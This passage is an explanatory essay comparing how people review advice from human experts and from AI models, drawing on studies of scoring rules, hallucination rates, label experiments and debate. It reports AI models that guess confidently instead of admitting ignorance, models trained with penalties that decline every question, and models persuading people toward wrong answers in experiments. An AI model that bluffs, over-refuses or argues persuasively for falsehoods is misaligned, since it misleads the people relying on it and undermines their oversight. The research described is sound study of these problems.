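Real evidence varies in strength, which makes full honesty even harder to sustain. Ottaviani and Sørensen's *Professional Advice* (1999) found that such an expert can credibly convey which way the evidence points, but not how strongly. A reviewer who asks "How sure are you?" may therefore get little more than the original recommendation. In some of Ottaviani and Sørensen's 2006 examples, however, experts who know their own ability want to exaggerate rather than sound cautious, because better experts tend to hold more extreme views.

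The direction of the distortion also depends on which mistakes are discovered. In these models, the evaluator learns the truth whatever the expert advises. In fraud work, mistaken blocks often stay hidden, so c is close to 0 for advice to block, and an analyst will look best by blocking too much.

People in a laboratory also misreport to protect their reputations. *Looking into Crystal Balls* describes an experiment in which reporters received private information and evaluators judged how well informed the reporters were. Reporters often misreported even when honesty could have been their best strategy. As the theory predicts, they were more truthful when the outcome was more uncertain beforehand. Contrary to the theory, evaluators reacted more strongly to a message's accuracy when reporters were more likely to misreport, although accuracy was then weaker evidence of how well informed the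 reporter was.

Experts may also leave out the conditions on their advice. *Why do experts give simple advice?* (2022) argues that conditions make advice better but also make the expert sound more confident, which hurts their reputation more if the advice fails. The analyst might tell the reviewer to block the order and omit "unless the customer confirms the new address", a condition the reviewer could have checked.

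### Admitting ignorance

An analyst who has no idea whether an order is fraudulent may still pretend to know. In *I Don't Know*, Backus and Little (2020) modelled experts who are either competent or incompetent and questions that are either answerable or not. A competent expert learns the answer if there is one, while an incompetent expert learns nothing. Saying "I don't know" could therefore mean that the question was unanswerable or that the expert is incompetent.

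In this model, checking whether the expert's prediction came true does little to encourage honesty. A wrong guess shows that the expert did not know, but so would saying "I don't know." Since a guess might turn out to be right, guessing is safer for the expert's reputation.

Backus and Little found that it helps more to check whether the question was answerable. A competent expert can then admit ignorance, expecting the manager to find out that nobody could have known. An incompetent expert can't tell which questions are answerable and risks giving a confident answer to an impossible one. In the fraud team, a senior analyst could review a sample of past orders and judge whether each file had contained enough evidence to decide. An analyst who claimed certainty about an order with almost no evidence would look worse than one who said they couldn't tell.

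### Penalties in training

A language model has no career, but developers can train it with a scoring rule like the one above. Software scores the model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The trained model can then behave like someone with a stake in the outcome.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that many scoring rules reward guessing. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a model loses nothing by guessing wrong instead of saying "I don't know". A model that guesses a stranger's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while one that says "I don't know" has no chance. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

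Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, the tests developers use to compare models. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit. On such tests, a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that admits uncertainty. They argue that adding a few tests for false statements won't change this while the main leaderboards reward guessing.

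They propose stating a confidence target t in each question's instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, which is the speaking threshold solved for c. A target of 80% means a penalty of 4 points, and a target of 90% means a penalty of 9.

Training experiments suggest that penalties change how often models answer. *TruthRL* (2025) reports that when "I don't know" earned the same score as a wrong answer, models soon almost stopped saying it. They kept saying it at a meaningful rate when right answers were rewarded, wrong ones were penalised and "I don't know" scored in between. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) uses the formula above and suggests a penalty of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis, where a model would need 99% confidence to answer.

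The penalty can also make models too cautious. *KARL* (2026) found that models trained with a fixed penalty of 1 often ended up declining every question. Early in training, a model gets many answers wrong, so declining scores better than trying. Once it always declines, all its responses earn the same score, so it has nothing more to learn from.

Researchers can also estimate the threshold a finished model uses. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) measured how confident Google's Gemma 3 27B was in its answers and how often it declined to answer. The model became more likely to decline than to answer only when its confidence fell below 38.6%. By the formula, a recommender would behave this way if the penalty for a wrong answer were about 0.63 times the reward for a right one. A threshold this low would be too risky for medical advice but may be fine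 for a quiz.

### How a training penalty differs from a stake

So training can work like a stake by making a model give recommendations mainly when they are likely to be right. But the penalty for mistakes was applied during training. The analyst can still lose something over the laptop order. If the model is wrong to advise blocking it, the model loses nothing, and the mistake won't change it unless someone later uses the case for training.

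This matters most when the consequences of a mistake change. If the shop starts selling $9,000 cameras, the analyst can see that a mistake would now be more embarrassing and take more care. A model may keep using its old threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) explains that training with a fixed penalty teaches a model only one trade-off between accuracy and the number of questions answered, so a different trade-off generally requires retraining or another model. It presents a training method meant to let one model follow a range of confidence targets. With such a model, the shop could state the confidence it wants for each order.

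The analyst may also worry about mistakes that nobody anticipated, since any of them could look careless. Training penalizes a model only for what the developer scored, so a model that learned to avoid false statements about birthdays may not have learned to mention that the account history failed to load.

The model lacks some of the analyst's reasons to agree with a colleague, such as protecting their chances of promotion. It could still learn to favour expected answers if its training rewarded them, so the shop has to test for this as well.

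### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures guessing with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to answer correctly. The rest are partial answers and questions the model declined. A rate of 50% therefore means that half of these failures were wrong answers, not that half of the model's answers were wrong.

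Some of the most capable models still guess on more than half of the questions they can't answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026) reports 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for the older Gemini 4 Argon.

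Which model is best depends on the cost of a wrong answer. The overall score on this test, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines, deducts as much for a wrong answer as it awards for a right one, so c is 1. The published figures also make it possible to work out roughly how three of the models would score at other costs:

| Model | Right answers | Wrong answers | Score at c = 0 | Score at c = 1 | Score at c = 4 |
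| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 65 | 48 | −4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 58 | 54 | 40 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 48 | 46 | 40 |

Opus 5.5 gets the most questions right, so it ranks first if wrong answers carry no penalty. With a penalty of c = 4, it would do worse than a model that declined every question. Its answers are right about 79% of the time, compared with 93% for Carbon and 96% for Argon. A reviewer who can easily look up each answer might still prefer Opus 5.5, but one who can't check would be better off with either Gemini model.

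These rates come from questions about facts. They don't show how often a model would guess about fraud when given an order file, or whether Google achieved its low rates through a training penalty or some other way.

### A model's record and its maker's reputation

The company that makes a model has a reputation to protect. If the model gives bad advice often enough, customers may leave, which gives the company a reason to improve it. But one wrongly blocked laptop order will hardly affect a company with millions of customers. The company's reputation may also depend on the leaderboards that Kalai and colleagues criticise for rewarding guesses, in which case it could gain customers by letting its models guess.

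Companies also choose which results to publish, and can revise them. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI raised some of Astra's published figures after its launch and kept changing others. Such changes may be honest corrections, but a shop that relied on the original figures would have to reconsider.

A model's record on the shop's own orders is better evidence than its maker's reputation, and often better than a colleague's reputation, which may rest on a few memorable cases, a confident manner, or opinions people have copied from each other. The record is most useful when it covers many cases with known outcomes, those cases resemble the orders the shop now receives, and the model has not changed. A colleague's reputation is more useful for unusual cases, where no record exists but people know from experience that the colleague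 is careful and asks for help.

### When an update makes the record stale

People change their habits slowly, so a colleague's record from last year is usually still a fair guide. A new version of a model can behave very differently from the old one, even under a similar name. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a guessing rate of 92%, compared with 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, on the same version of the test, according to a September article by Artificial Analysis (2026). Astra's accuracy was also four percentage points higher. A business that had learned to distrust Sol's factual claims would have distrusted Astra's too much if it had judged them by Sol's record.

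Updates can also make models worse in some respects. Gemini 4 Carbon has more knowledge than Argon but guesses more. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on one coding test because it was more likely to omit key facts. Someone who trusted the older model to give complete answers would have had no warning.

An update that makes a model more accurate can still make review less effective. Suppose the old fraud model is wrong on 10% of orders, mostly gifts, and reviewers have learned to examine gifts closely. They catch 80% of its errors, which leaves 2% of orders wrong. The new version is wrong on 8% of orders, mostly business orders. If the reviewers keep concentrating on gifts and catch 20% of the errors, 6.4% of orders end up wrong.

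The shop can guard against this by running the new version on stored orders before using it, and showing reviewers where it disagrees with the old version. The shop may not have time to build a record from live orders. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) links to a report that OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol after seven days, and a shop may wait much longer to learn which payments were fraudulent.

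A reviewer who compares results from different versions of a test could also mistake a change in the questions for a change in the model. Gemini 4 Argon had a guessing rate of 15% on the first version of AA-Omniscience and 4% on the next, which dropped questions that had become too easy.

### Trust after a mistake

People often change how much they rely on an adviser after it makes a mistake, and the change may be larger when the adviser is a machine. Andrew Prahl and Lyn Van Swol asked 160 students to forecast schedules for hospital operating rooms, a task that was new to them. The students received advice from either an "advanced computer system" or a human specialist. According to Quartz, they reported equal trust in both at the start. After seven of the 14 trials, the adviser gave them bad advice. Use of the computer's advice fell from 70% to less than 45%, while use of the human's fell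 by about 5%.

How much one error should matter depends on what the students expected of the adviser. Suppose they thought it equally likely to be good, and right 90% of the time, or poor, and right 60% of the time. After seven correct answers, they should think the next has about an 88% chance of being right. One mistake should lower that only to about 84%, so by that standard the students who abandoned the computer overreacted.

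But a larger drop could be reasonable if they thought a fault would make the computer repeat its mistake, while a person would notice the mistake and correct it. Prahl suggested that people see a willingness to learn from mistakes as something they share with a human adviser. He also thought people expect near-perfection from computers because ordinary software rarely fails at simple tasks.

*Understanding algorithm aversion* (Prahl and Van Swol, 2017) did not replicate the earlier finding that people generally use human advice more than automated advice. The difference appeared after bad advice, which fits Dietvorst and colleagues' account of algorithm aversion.

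Later evidence suggests the reaction depends on the situation. In the house-price experiment by Aghazadeh and colleagues, a known error rate seemed to count against the algorithm only when participants expected scrutiny from a lender. People who have used chatbots for years may also be less shocked by a machine's mistake than students were around 2016, though none of these experiments tested that.

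### How people think their partner sees them

The reviewer also has a reputation, including with the person whose advice they are judging. In *The dynamics of trust*, Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000) studied this in two experiments. Operators ran a simulated industrial process and could hand over tasks to a partner, which was either an automatic system or, as far as the operators knew, another person.

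In the first experiment, operators handed over more work when they trusted their partner more, whether that partner was a person or a machine. But the link was weaker for human partners, so a given loss of trust went with a smaller change in how they divided the work. This resembles the students' milder reaction to a human adviser's mistake.

In the second experiment, operators with a human partner were also affected by how trustworthy they thought that partner considered them. This belief was crucial when they allocated tasks to a person, but not when they allocated them to automation. A fraud reviewer might similarly leave a difficult order to the analyst, or insist on handling it, because of what the reviewer imagines the analyst thinks of them rather than which of the two is more likely to be right.

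Other people's opinions can still affect how a reviewer uses a machine. Dietvorst and colleagues cite research in which people judged professionals more harshly for seeking advice from an algorithm than from a human. A reviewer who worries about this may avoid a good model. With a human partner, the reviewer may also misjudge what the partner thinks. Lewandowsky and colleagues concluded that people would work together better if they judged more accurately how others see them.

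## Experiments that compare human and machine advisers directly

To find out whether reviewers treat a machine's advice differently from a colleague's, researchers can keep the advice the same and change only its supposed source. In a label experiment, everyone sees the same advice, but the researchers tell some people, at random, that a person gave it and tell the others that a machine did. For the $900 laptop order, half of the reviewers would read that an analyst advised blocking the payment, and half that a model did. The label effect is

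average outcome with the machine label − average outcome with the human label

Because the file and the wording are identical, any difference beyond chance comes from the label. Researchers might measure the share of wrong advice that people reject, the share of right advice they reject, or how far they move towards the advice. The house-price experiment by Aghazadeh and colleagues used this design.

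A label experiment can't test effects that depend on whether the adviser is actually a person or a machine. A real analyst makes different mistakes from a model, words advice differently and can answer questions. The "colleague" is usually only a word on a screen, so participants don't risk offending anyone by questioning the advice.

Reviewers who treat the same advice differently when it is labelled as a colleague's rather than a machine's are not always biased. They may reasonably assume the colleague knows something that isn't in the file, such as what the customer said on the phone.

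### Teachers and a wrong mark

The clearest evidence that people correct a machine less than a colleague comes from a study of 1,339 Greek teachers, *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026). Each teacher reviewed a proposed mark of 5 out of 10 for a pupil's exercise with five answers, using a list stating which answers were right. Some teachers saw work with four right answers, which deserved 8, so the proposed mark was too harsh. The rest saw work with only one right answer, which deserved 2, so the mark was too lenient. The researchers attributed the proposed mark at random to a colleague or an AI grader.

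The teachers then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the deserved mark. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points off in either case.

| Proposed mark | Average gap, human label | Average gap, AI label | Raw difference | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.20 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
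| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.12 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

Teachers corrected harsh marks less when they thought an AI system had given them. Goulas and colleagues describe the gap as 22% larger, which is the adjusted difference of 0.30 divided by the gap under the human label. The raw difference is only about 14%. The adjusted figure accounts for the teachers' subject, county, age, experience and usual leniency, among other things. Such adjustments are legitimate and can make an estimate more precise, but random assignment should already have made the groups similar on average. The size of the effect therefore remains uncertain, because it grows by half after adjustment.

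For lenient marks, the label made no significant difference, but the interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks, in either direction. A combined analysis did find that the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient marks.

The proposed mark mattered much more than whether it was labelled as a colleague's or an AI's. Assuming nobody gave more than 8, teachers who saw a harsh mark removed about 54% of the error when they attributed it to a colleague and 47% when they attributed it to AI, so about half of an obvious error remained in both cases.

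Teachers could easily work out the deserved mark from the list of right and wrong answers, so the experiment measured their willingness to overrule a mark more than their ability to spot a mistake. Some may also have had reasons to depart from the list. In their comments, teachers said a grader should consider illness, learning difficulties and family circumstances. A colleague who gave a generous mark might have known about such things, while an AI system probably would not have.

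The effect on harsh marks was clear among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. It was close to zero among older teachers and those without the other characteristics. Some of the intervals overlap, and Goulas and colleagues advise caution about differences between the groups, so the result does not establish that teachers who are confident with technology make worse reviewers.

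### Why the teachers deferred

After giving their mark, the teachers rated the grader's ability, intentions, fairness and responsibility, and how well they understood its reasoning. Goulas and colleagues used these ratings in a mediation analysis, which tries to split an effect into the routes it might have taken. The route through each rating is a product:

indirect effect = (effect of the label on the rating) × (link between the rating and the gap)

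For harsh marks, the indirect effect was 0.218 for ability and 0.143 for responsibility, or 73% and 47% of the total effect of 0.30. These shares add up to 120%, so they must overlap.

They are also only suggestive, because the researchers randomised the label but not the teachers' opinions of the grader. A teacher who had just kept a harsh mark might justify that decision by rating the grader as competent. General respect for authority, for example, could also lead a teacher both to rate the grader highly and to keep its mark.

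The ability result is also hard to reconcile with the teachers' ratings. Goulas and colleagues interpret it as the AI label raising the grader's perceived ability, which then made teachers defer, but they also report that teachers rated the AI grader's ability lower than the human's for both harsh and lenient marks. If the label lowered perceived ability, it could have increased deference through that route only if teachers who thought more highly of the grader corrected its mark more, which is the opposite of deference. Adjusting for the teachers' characteristics might resolve the conflict, but the reason for the deference is unclear.

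### Firing a teacher on a score

Three Dutch experiments found no general tendency to defer to algorithms. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, asked people to act as school board members and choose which of three new teachers to let go. Each teacher had a written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 predicting future performance. The score came from either an algorithm or consultants, and participants read that it was 95% accurate. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide whether to believe the score or the evaluation.

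| Participants | Followed the score, algorithm | Followed the score, human experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 605 members of the public | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 members of the public | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

About nine in ten people rejected the score regardless of its source. Among the public, the label made no detectable difference. The combined results of the first two experiments don't rule out a fairly modest label effect, which could have raised the share of people accepting the score from 10.5% to about 15%.

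The civil servants followed the algorithm less than they followed the human experts. They took part in February 2021, just after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authorities had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of possible benefits fraud. Tax officials wrongly accused many families, and the government resigned. A third of the civil servants knew of the algorithm's role. Among those who had not heard of public bodies using algorithms, the gap was smaller and not significant (6.9% against 8.8%). Alon-Barkat and Busuioc therefore attribute the distrust to the scandal. This is plausible, but they had no earlier group of civil servants for comparison.

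The researchers also tested whether people accept advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. In the second experiment, participants of Dutch descent followed a low score 12.3% of the time if the teacher had a Moroccan surname and 8.6% if she had a Dutch one. The difference was significant only in a one-sided test and was no larger when the advice came from an algorithm. Among the civil servants it was reversed, at 5.0% for a Moroccan surname and 8.3% for a Dutch one, perhaps also because of the scandal.

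The questions in these experiments had no correct answer. A person who believed the 95% figure might sensibly have followed the score, so a low rate of following it does not prove that people were good at rejecting bad advice.

### When people expect the machine to be better

Whether a machine label helps or hurts can depend on what people think machines are good at. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) asked people to make four kinds of judgment. Participants answered, saw advice labelled as coming from a human or an AI, and could then change their answer. The advice was the same under both labels and was actually the average of about 50 people's answers. The researchers told everyone that it was 80% accurate.

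| Task | Expected to do better | Changed their answer, AI label | Changed their answer, human label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dating a painting | AI | 52.3% | 46.0% |
| Recognising a city | AI | 54.5% | 48.2% |
| Guessing someone's income level | AI | 47.5% | 41.8% |
| Detecting sarcasm | People | 34.0% | 39.8% |

People were more likely to use advice when it was labelled as coming from the source they expected to be better at the task. Once they had decided to use it, they changed their answers by similar amounts whether the label said human or machine. Vodrahalli and colleagues therefore propose that people first decide whether to use the advice and then how much to change their answer, and that the label affects only the first decision.

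The extra attention helped in some tasks. Accuracy on paintings rose by 11.8 percentage points after people saw advice labelled as coming from an AI, compared with 7.1 points when the label said it came from a human. On sarcasm, accuracy rose by 3.3 points under both labels, partly because more of the advice was wrong.

### Doctors who distrust the label but follow the advice

Doctors have shown less sign of treating the two labels differently. Vodrahalli and colleagues also asked 37 dermatologists whether they would biopsy a skin lesion, using advice from a real image classifier. The dermatologists changed their answers at almost the same rate whether the advice was labeled as AI (29.7%) or human (29.8%), and their accuracy rose by about six points in each group. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a modest difference. The human adviser was a stranger, so dermatologists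 might respond differently to a colleague they know and trust.

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, ran an experiment with 138 radiologists and 127 doctors from internal and emergency medicine. Each doctor diagnosed eight cases from chest X-rays, with advice that was wrong in two of them. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers told some doctors it came from an AI system.

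Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when it was labelled as coming from AI, but the label did not detectably affect their diagnoses or those of the other doctors. Wrong advice made both groups much less accurate, regardless of the label. About 28% of radiologists and 42% of the other doctors gave a wrong diagnosis every time they received wrong advice, while 28% of radiologists and 17% of the other doctors rejected it every time. Each doctor saw only two wrong recommendations, so these figures are a rough guide to how easily an individual doctor is misled.

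A reviewer's stated distrust of AI is therefore poor evidence that they will catch its mistakes. The Greek teachers, too, were on average slightly unwilling to let AI grade work, yet they corrected its harsh marks less than they corrected a colleague's.

Gaube and colleagues point out that doctors usually examine a case themselves before asking a colleague for advice, and then discuss that advice. In the experiment, the advice came with the X-ray and nobody could discuss it, so even the "human" advice was presented the way a machine's usually is.

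### Changing the wording as well as the label

Keeping the wording of advice identical and changing only its label isolates the effect of the supposed source, but people may also react to how the advice sounds. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, varied style and label separately. They showed 285 US adults financial advice written in the style of an AI assistant, a certified planner or an online forum, while keeping the facts, figures, reasoning and recommendation the same. They labelled the advice correctly, incorrectly or not at all.

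Participants rated the expert-style advice above the AI-style advice on nine of ten measures, including clarity, trust and willingness to follow it. The differences were small to moderate, at 0.20 to 0.47 standard deviations. Without labels, the expert style still scored higher on eight measures, so the preference did not depend on knowing the source. Adding correct labels changed little. When AI-style advice was labeled as human, people rated its overall quality and fit with the situation about 0.42 standard deviations higher than when it had no label.

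A second paper by the same researchers, *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), appears to use the same 285 people, so it is not independent evidence. It also reports that style affected judgments of the message and its safety, while an expert label mainly made the source seem more knowledgeable.

Neither paper shows whether people would catch bad advice, because participants only rated the advice and reported what they would do. The researchers wrote the expert and forum versions by hand, based on an AI-generated original. Other planners or models might write quite differently, and a model can easily imitate a financial planner. A firm that lets a model write in the style of a senior analyst could therefore make the model's recommendations more convincing without making them better.

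### AI compared with a diagnostic test

A professional could also treat a model as an instrument, like a thermometer, and weigh its readings by their known accuracy. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) tested this with 372 Danish primary care doctors in *AI adoption by human experts*. The doctors read about patients with a suspected urinary tract infection, estimated the chance of a bacterial infection and decided whether to prescribe antibiotics. They then saw a result from either an AI tool or a urine dipstick, a familiar chemical test, and could revise both judgments. The researchers gave the two sources the same accuracy.

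The doctors changed their estimates 41% less in response to the AI tool than to the dipstick, and about a third largely ignored the AI tool. These doctors worked in clinics that used less technology, but they otherwise practised and prescribed similarly to the rest. Many doctors said they did not understand how the tool turned patient data into a prediction.

Those who did use the tool misread it in a particular way. Published figures for the dipstick help to explain the mistake. It detects 81% of infections and correctly clears 58% of patients without one. By Bayes' theorem, each result multiplies the odds of infection by a likelihood ratio:

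positive result: 0.81 / 0.42 = 1.93

negative result: 0.19 / 0.58 = 0.33

A positive result roughly doubles the odds of infection, raising a 50% chance to 66%, while a negative result cuts the odds to a third, lowering a 50% chance to 25%. The doctors allowed for this difference with the dipstick. With the AI tool, they responded about correctly to positive results but treated negative ones as no more informative than positive ones, which would lower a 50% chance to only 34% after a negative result. They also prescribed antibiotics more often after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick.

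In another part of the experiment, the AI's prediction sometimes already took the dipstick result into account. The doctors still reacted to the dipstick almost as if it were new evidence, even though the researchers had explained the overlap. Agarwal and colleagues found the same double counting when radiologists used AI predictions.

The doctors did not treat AI like an instrument they knew, perhaps because it was AI or perhaps because it was new. Testing them on a new chemical test with the same accuracy would have helped to separate these explanations, since they might have misread that too. The experiment also had no human adviser, so we can't tell from it whether the doctors would have given a colleague's opinion more weight than the AI's.

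### Questioning one expert or hearing two

The experiments so far all presented fixed advice. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges could question the adviser. The judges chose between two answers to a hard question about a short story they had not read. In some sessions, they questioned a single expert who had read the story and who argued for the right answer half the time and for the wrong one otherwise. In other sessions, two experts each argued for a different answer. Experts could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine.

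With human experts, many of them from New York University's debating team, judges were right 74% of the time after questioning one expert and 84% after hearing two debate. The debates were also about a third shorter than the sessions with one expert. With GPT-4 as the expert, judges were right 80% of the time with one and 78% with two, not a detectable difference.

Questioning a single expert often failed because the judges did not know what to ask for. In 52% of their mistakes with single human experts, the judges had not obtained the key evidence from an expert who was arguing for the wrong answer. An opposing expert who has read the story knows what the first is leaving out and has a reason to mention it.

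Single human experts and GPT-4 misled judges in different ways:

| Expert | Judges right when the expert argued for the right answer | Judges right when the expert argued for the wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human | About 88% | 60% |
| GPT-4 | 74% | 87% |

(The 88% follows from the overall 74% if half of the sessions were of each kind.)

The judges caught 60% of the human experts' wrong answers and 87% of GPT-4's, but they also rejected about 12% of the human experts' right answers and 26% of GPT-4's. GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers and not very convincing when it was right. It offered less than half as many quotations as the human experts and often repeated its own.

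The judges did better with GPT-4 because half of its answers were wrong, so catching errors mattered a lot. If the experts had been right 90% of the time and the judges had behaved the same way, the judges would have been right on about 85% of questions with human experts and 75% with GPT-4. Accepting every answer would have made them right on 90% in both cases. Judges who knew the experts were usually right would presumably have been less suspicious, so these figures illustrate the trade-off between catching wrong answers and accepting right ones rather than predict how judges would behave.

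The study was small, with 19 people acting as judges and experts. The researchers added the single-expert and GPT-4 sessions partway through, so the conditions may differ in other ways. Michael and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful and honest may have made GPT-4 worse at deception.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) later reports that both human and language-model judges assessed controversial factual claims more accurately with AI debaters than with a single adviser. The lack of a benefit with GPT-4 in 2023 may therefore have reflected that model, or how the researchers used it, more than a general limit of debate between machines.

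### Persuading people of right and wrong answers

By late 2024, some models were more persuasive than people, even when arguing for wrong answers. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), 888 people took a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Some worked alone. Others chatted with a person or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, and their partner argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. Quiz takers earned money for right answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answer they argued for. Quiz takers knew their partner might be a person or an AI, but did not know which.

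| Partner | Accuracy when the partner argued for the right answer | Accuracy when the partner argued for the wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |

Claude helped more than the human persuaders when it was right and did more harm when it was wrong. Which was the better partner therefore depends on how often it argued for the right answer. If that share is q, the two are equally good when

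82.4q + 55.1(1 − q) = 78.0q + 62.4(1 − q)

which gives a q of about 0.62. Above that, people would do better with Claude, provided that they kept responding in the same way. A more persuasive adviser is an advantage when the advice is usually good, but it makes each remaining error harder to catch.

Claude wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for the human persuaders, and used more words that express complete certainty, such as "totally". The researchers found that this certainty accounted for part of Claude's advantage, although they measured only how often such words appeared.

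Claude's advantage over human persuaders started at about 13 percentage points and fell by about one point per question, mainly because people became less willing to accept its wrong answers. When quiz takers stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they agreed with Claude less often afterwards (60.5% of the time compared with 72.6%). After a similar experience with a human persuader, agreement hardly changed (59.1% compared with 60.0%).

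The fall in agreement with Claude resembles the sharper loss of trust in machines that Prahl and Van Swol observed, but nobody had told the quiz takers that they were dealing with a machine. They may have guessed, or they may have been reacting to the way Claude argued. Using another language model to analyze the chats, Liu and colleagues found many more repeated rhetorical patterns in Claude's than in the human persuaders'. Agreement with Claude fell only to about the level of agreement with people, so quiz takers may have trusted it too much at first and then corrected for this.

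The follow-up with DeepSeek v3, another 2024 model, found a smaller difference. People accepted its wrong answers more often than the human persuaders' wrong answers (34.7% against 28.2%), but acceptance of right answers did not differ significantly. Liu and colleagues compared DeepSeek with the human persuaders from the first experiment, so participants were not randomly assigned to the two groups.

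### Why the results differ

GPT-4 was easy to catch when it argued for wrong answers, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet was harder to catch than a person. Claude was the newer model, but it was also compared with weaker humans, online workers who typed a few words about trivia. GPT-4 was compared mostly with experienced debaters who had read the story they were arguing about. The judges in that experiment could also ask for genuine quotations from the story. The people taking the trivia quiz were not allowed to look anything up, and a persuasive adviser has more influence over someone who can't check their claims.

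Reviewers' ability to check the advice also helps to explain the results of some of the label experiments. The doctors in Gaube and colleagues' study had the X-ray but often lacked the skill to see that the advice was wrong, so bad advice misled them under either label. The Dutch participants had a written evaluation that contradicted the score, and most of them preferred the evaluation under either label. A label can change few decisions if nearly everyone already accepts the advice or nearly everyone already rejects it.

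The Greek teachers do not fit this pattern neatly, because they had a list of right answers and still deferred more to AI. One difference is that they could change a mark by a single point, while the Dutch participants had to choose which teacher to fire. A slight preference for the machine's judgment would affect a mark but might not change a firing decision.

The direction of the error is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A low score for a well-reviewed teacher is also a harsh judgment, yet the Dutch participants did not follow the algorithm more than they followed the human experts. Harshness might matter more in grading, where strictness can look like competence. Researchers would have to vary the direction of the error in other kinds of work to find out.

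Expertise does not explain the differences in response either. Radiologists and dermatologists showed no clear label effect on their decisions, but the Greek teachers were professionals too. The Danish doctors, who discounted AI heavily, were comparing it with a test they had used for years. Expectations about a task and recent events such as the Dutch scandal seem to affect people's responses at least as much as professional training does.

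These findings make it risky for a fraud team to assume that a label effect found in another field applies to its own reviewers. The team could run its own label experiment on old orders with known outcomes, measuring both false overrides and caught errors. The experiment should include wrong advice to block and wrong advice to allow, since reviewers may treat them differently.

### Conditions that the experiments did not vary

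Even a perfect experiment that changed only whether advice was labelled as human or machine could not show why a reviewer's position differs between a colleague and a model. The difference depends on the ability to question the adviser, the social penalty for objecting, independence, accountability and the adviser's stake in the outcome. To isolate one of these factors, researchers would have to vary it while keeping the others fixed, for both a human and a machine adviser. None of the experiments in this section did so.

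| Condition | What the experiments did |
| --- | --- |
| Questioning | Michael and colleagues and Liu and colleagues allowed live exchanges with people and models, but had no matching groups that received the same advice without an exchange. |
| Social cost of objecting | None varied it. The human advisers were strangers or fictional colleagues, with no power over the reviewer. |
| Independence | Huang and colleagues varied whether the AI's prediction already included the dipstick result, but had no human adviser. |
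| Answerability | Goulas and colleagues measured how responsible the grader seemed, but did not vary whether anyone could call the grader to account. |
| Stake | Liu and colleagues paid human persuaders for winning agreement, whether or not they were right. They did not compare paid persuaders with unpaid ones. |

The largest gap in these experiments is the social discomfort of objecting, because this is where a machine might have the clearest advantage. Telling reviewers that an unnamed colleague gave a mark does not recreate the discomfort of contradicting the person who trained them. An experiment could have reviewers question the same wrong advice from either a senior colleague they will work with again or a model. Researchers could then count how many reviewers noticed each error and how many of those spoke up.
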